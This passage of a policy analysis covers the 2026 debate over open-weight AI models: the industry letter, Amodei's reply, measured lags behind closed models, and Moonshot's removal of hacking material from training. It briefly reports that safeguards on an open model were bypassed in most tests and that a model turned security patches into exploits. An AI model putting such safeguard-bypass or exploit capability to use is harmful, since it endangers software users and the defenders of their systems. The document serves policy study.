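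On 24 July a large group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they opposed "premature restrictions". They argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, that outsiders can find faults in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Nvidia, Meta and Google signed, and OpenAI joined later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, and Anthropic was not among them.

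Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that those with dangerous capabilities may be riskier than closed models, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and no one can withdraw the weights. He left open the possibility of making such models safe, and mentioned research that might help. He thought banning American businesses from using them would be pointless, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chips for China and action against large-scale distillation.

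Neither Amodei nor the signatories wanted a ban, and both wanted targeted measures against the improper copying of closed models. They disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but they had different dangers in mind. The letter is mostly about cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Amodei's example was biology, where he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. Both could be right, in which case a single rule for all open models would be a poor fit.

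A deeper disagreement is about when safeguards should apply. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This works well for a product that the maker can recall, but by the time someone demonstrates harm from an open-weight model, it is already on other people's computers. Amodei's tests would come before release, but they could also block a useful model because of harm that would never have happened.

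OpenAI tried to support both sides. Its *Open weights and AI for all*, from August 2025, called AI models "a form of soft power" and presented the company's own open-weight models as a way to spread American ones. A year later, a spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The company did not explain how open models would fit into this framework. The Axios headline overstates both companies' positions, since OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights and Anthropic rejected a ban.

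David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 he said the company's strategy was "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). After the release of K3, he warned against controls driven by fear and by "companies seeking regulatory capture". He repeated the accusation against Amodei in August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Masnick similarly accused Altman in 2023 of using fear of AI to win regulation.

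Amodei's proposal answers part of this, because it would exempt less capable models, including those of start-ups and universities. Whether it answers the rest depends on how the tests work. Suppose an open model and a closed one are equally good at helping with a cyberattack, and each refuses when asked. A tester who counts refusals would pass both, but one who follows Seger and colleagues would first try to remove the refusals. That is much easier with the open model, so the tester might pass only the closed one. This result would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit closed developers such as Anthropic. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules of this kind would favour closed systems and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

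Anthropic's opponents have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many of the other signatories host those models or build products on them. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described how a company can earn money from a model it gives away, for instance by selling the computing power to run it.

Foreign developers are a more serious problem for Amodei's plan than his motives are. He acknowledged that the tests would have to be global and that the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought this was possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. No such agreement existed when he published his statement, on the day Moonshot had planned to release K3's weights.

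## How far open-weight models trail, and what that leaves for regulators

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. A government can test its own companies' closed models carefully, but once a developer elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can use that one instead, regardless of what the tests found. Schneier and Waldo's argument against relying on the large companies holds only if the lag is short, while the argument for supervising those companies depends on regulators having enough time to act before open-weight models catch up.

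### Three months, or six to seven

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine learning writer Raschka measured the lag in general ability using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

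On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's upgrade of Kimi K3, with a score of 337. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November. Nobody released a better open-weight model in the following month, so the lag had grown to 93 days by the time Raschka wrote. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

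The 64-day figure is more relevant to someone preparing for a danger, because it measures how long only closed models had this level of ability. The 93-day figure measures how dated the best downloadable model had become.

Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking. They work with Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and in October 2026 they used a version of that index built for cybersecurity. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, when those OpenAI models were about four to five months old.

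The two figures differ mainly because a model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far from it in another, though Lee and Barry also published before the weights of K3.1 Pro came out. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But in a British and American study of hacking ability, it scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The hacking lag may be shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

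The measured lag can vary by months depending on the method. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months when it counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. The lag was six months when the open model had to score strictly higher. *How far behind are open models?* also found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A plausible reason is that open developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests.

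These comparisons all leave out unreleased models, because outsiders cannot test them. Epoch AI notes that leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in June. The published lag would be three months, although the lab would have had the capability for five. A regulator could use the extra two months only if the lab disclosed the model to it in January.

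### How the memo's predictions have fared

Sernau's prediction that open models would stay close has held up well. Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, only slightly less than in early 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. Sernau may have been too early in judging that open models were close, though. SemiAnalysis, which had published the memo, later described Llama-2-70B as the first open model to approach the frontier, and Meta released it after the memo, in July 2023. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly.

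His prediction that open models would overtake closed ones has not come true, at least for the best closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis's main index and open models held the next four. Open developers have beaten individual closed models, though. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index at its launch in October, before Moonshot had published the weights.

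Open models have also long since passed the systems Sernau was writing about. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 126 and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, a score of 133. By then OpenAI had better models. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, calls this "perpetual catch-up", in which the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

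In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee forecast that open models were unlikely to outclass the best closed ones within three years. With about two months left, the committee looks right and Sernau wrong. But the forecast would hold even if open models trailed by only a few weeks for the whole three years, which would leave regulators very little time.

Sernau was furthest off about how open models would improve. He expected people to improve small models through cheap fine-tuning, and his favourite examples had 13 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than 200 times as many. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by keeping that base and adding much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This resembles one part of the memo, since Moonshot improved an existing model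 instead of starting again, but it took a well-funded company and a great deal of computation.

In August 2025, Epoch AI researchers found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). A hobbyist can therefore run a model at home that matches the best of the previous year, though large developers usually train these small models too.

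Most writers who used the memo to argue about regulation did so in 2023. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, a 2025 paper that cites the memo, is mainly about how outside contributors change open models and whether those changes improve the models. That topic is closer to competition, Sernau's subject, than to licensing.

### Who publishes the weights

The most important open-weight models now come from a small number of companies, most of them Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists eight key releases from 2023 and 2024, of which two were Chinese, both from DeepSeek. Nine of the ten it lists from January 2025 to August 2026 were Chinese, and the exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss. No volunteer project appears on the list. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models and found that only 23 had beaten every earlier open model.

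Use of open models was already concentrated when hobbyists were expected to take over. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) examined almost 350,000 models on Hugging Face and found that more than 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. Most developers on the site worked alone, and a handful of companies had made the models commonly used in applications there. Download counts are a poor measure of misuse, however, since a fraudster needs only one obscure copy without safeguards.

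This is partly good news for regulators, who can easily keep a list of Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They could not have listed all the people in many countries whom Schneier and Waldo had imagined building capable models on laptops. Even running the largest models takes serious equipment. At half a byte per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so most users will probably rent it from a hosting company, which governments can also identify.

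But knowing who the developers are does not give the US or UK government authority over them. A US licensing rule could keep American companies from hosting a Chinese model, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing one in Beijing.

Even where a law does apply, a computation threshold might miss some of these models while covering those of a leading company only a few months ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch's much less certain estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is eleven times as high, which is above the threshold.

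US officials have another explanation for how Chinese developers keep up. They say Moonshot copied a closed model through distillation, which the company denies. The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

How much open developers depend on distillation matters for policy. If they need a closed model to copy, frontier labs can lengthen the lag by releasing a model to fewer people or by blocking customers who collect answers in bulk. This dependence would also help explain why open models follow so closely without taking the lead. If Moonshot instead relies mainly on its own research, such measures will achieve little. A lag of a few months is consistent with either explanation, and Moonshot did not disclose the model's training data or computation in its launch post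 for K3.1 Pro.

### What Moonshot's own precautions achieved

When a regulator cannot reach a developer, much depends on what the developer chooses to do. Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro was getting better at breaking into software as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it that skill. According to Maier, the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed that material from both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

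Moonshot then tested the effect of the removals using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and it succeeded if it ran code of its choice on the target within three attempts. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

Removing the material as a precaution doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks before the further training, which raised the score by 57.2 points. The precaution reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. General programming skill seems to account for much of the rest, and a developer cannot easily remove that without ruining the product. People with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

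Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that the company did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. In effect, it set itself a minimum lag behind closed models. Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so on this measure K3.1 Pro added little risk. DeepSeek's score also shows that one company's restraint has limited effect, because an attacker can choose the other model. All these figures come from Moonshot's in-house test.

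Other open developers have been less careful. The nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### What a regulator can do with the delay

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous skill on 1 January and the government learns of it that day. Anyone could download an open model with the same skill from around 1 April if open models trail by three months, or from around 1 August if they trail by seven. If officials need one month to test the closed model and defenders need two more to repair the systems at risk, they finish just in time with the shorter lag and four months early with the longer one. Both dates are rough because the lags are averages, and the next open model could arrive earlier or later than average.

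Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its skill at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August. Fasano and colleagues consider it similarly strong at building complete attacks, and in simulated tests simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and Epoch AI's cybersecurity index rates GLM-5.3 lower than Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165. Even so, Anthropic gave the defenders a head start by not publishing the weights in April.

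Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The two months of repairs in the example would therefore have to include the time people take to install them.

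Governments can also test a foreign model after its release, even if they have no power to license it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but well behind the strongest closed American models. Hospitals and power companies can use such assessments to judge how urgently they need to prepare.

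None of these measures stops the skill from spreading. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. As long as developers elsewhere were free to publish comparable models, controlling access to Mythos could delay that outcome but not prevent it.

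Even a seven-month delay might not be enough to prepare for the biological threats that worry Amodei, because defences against them take far longer to build than software fixes.
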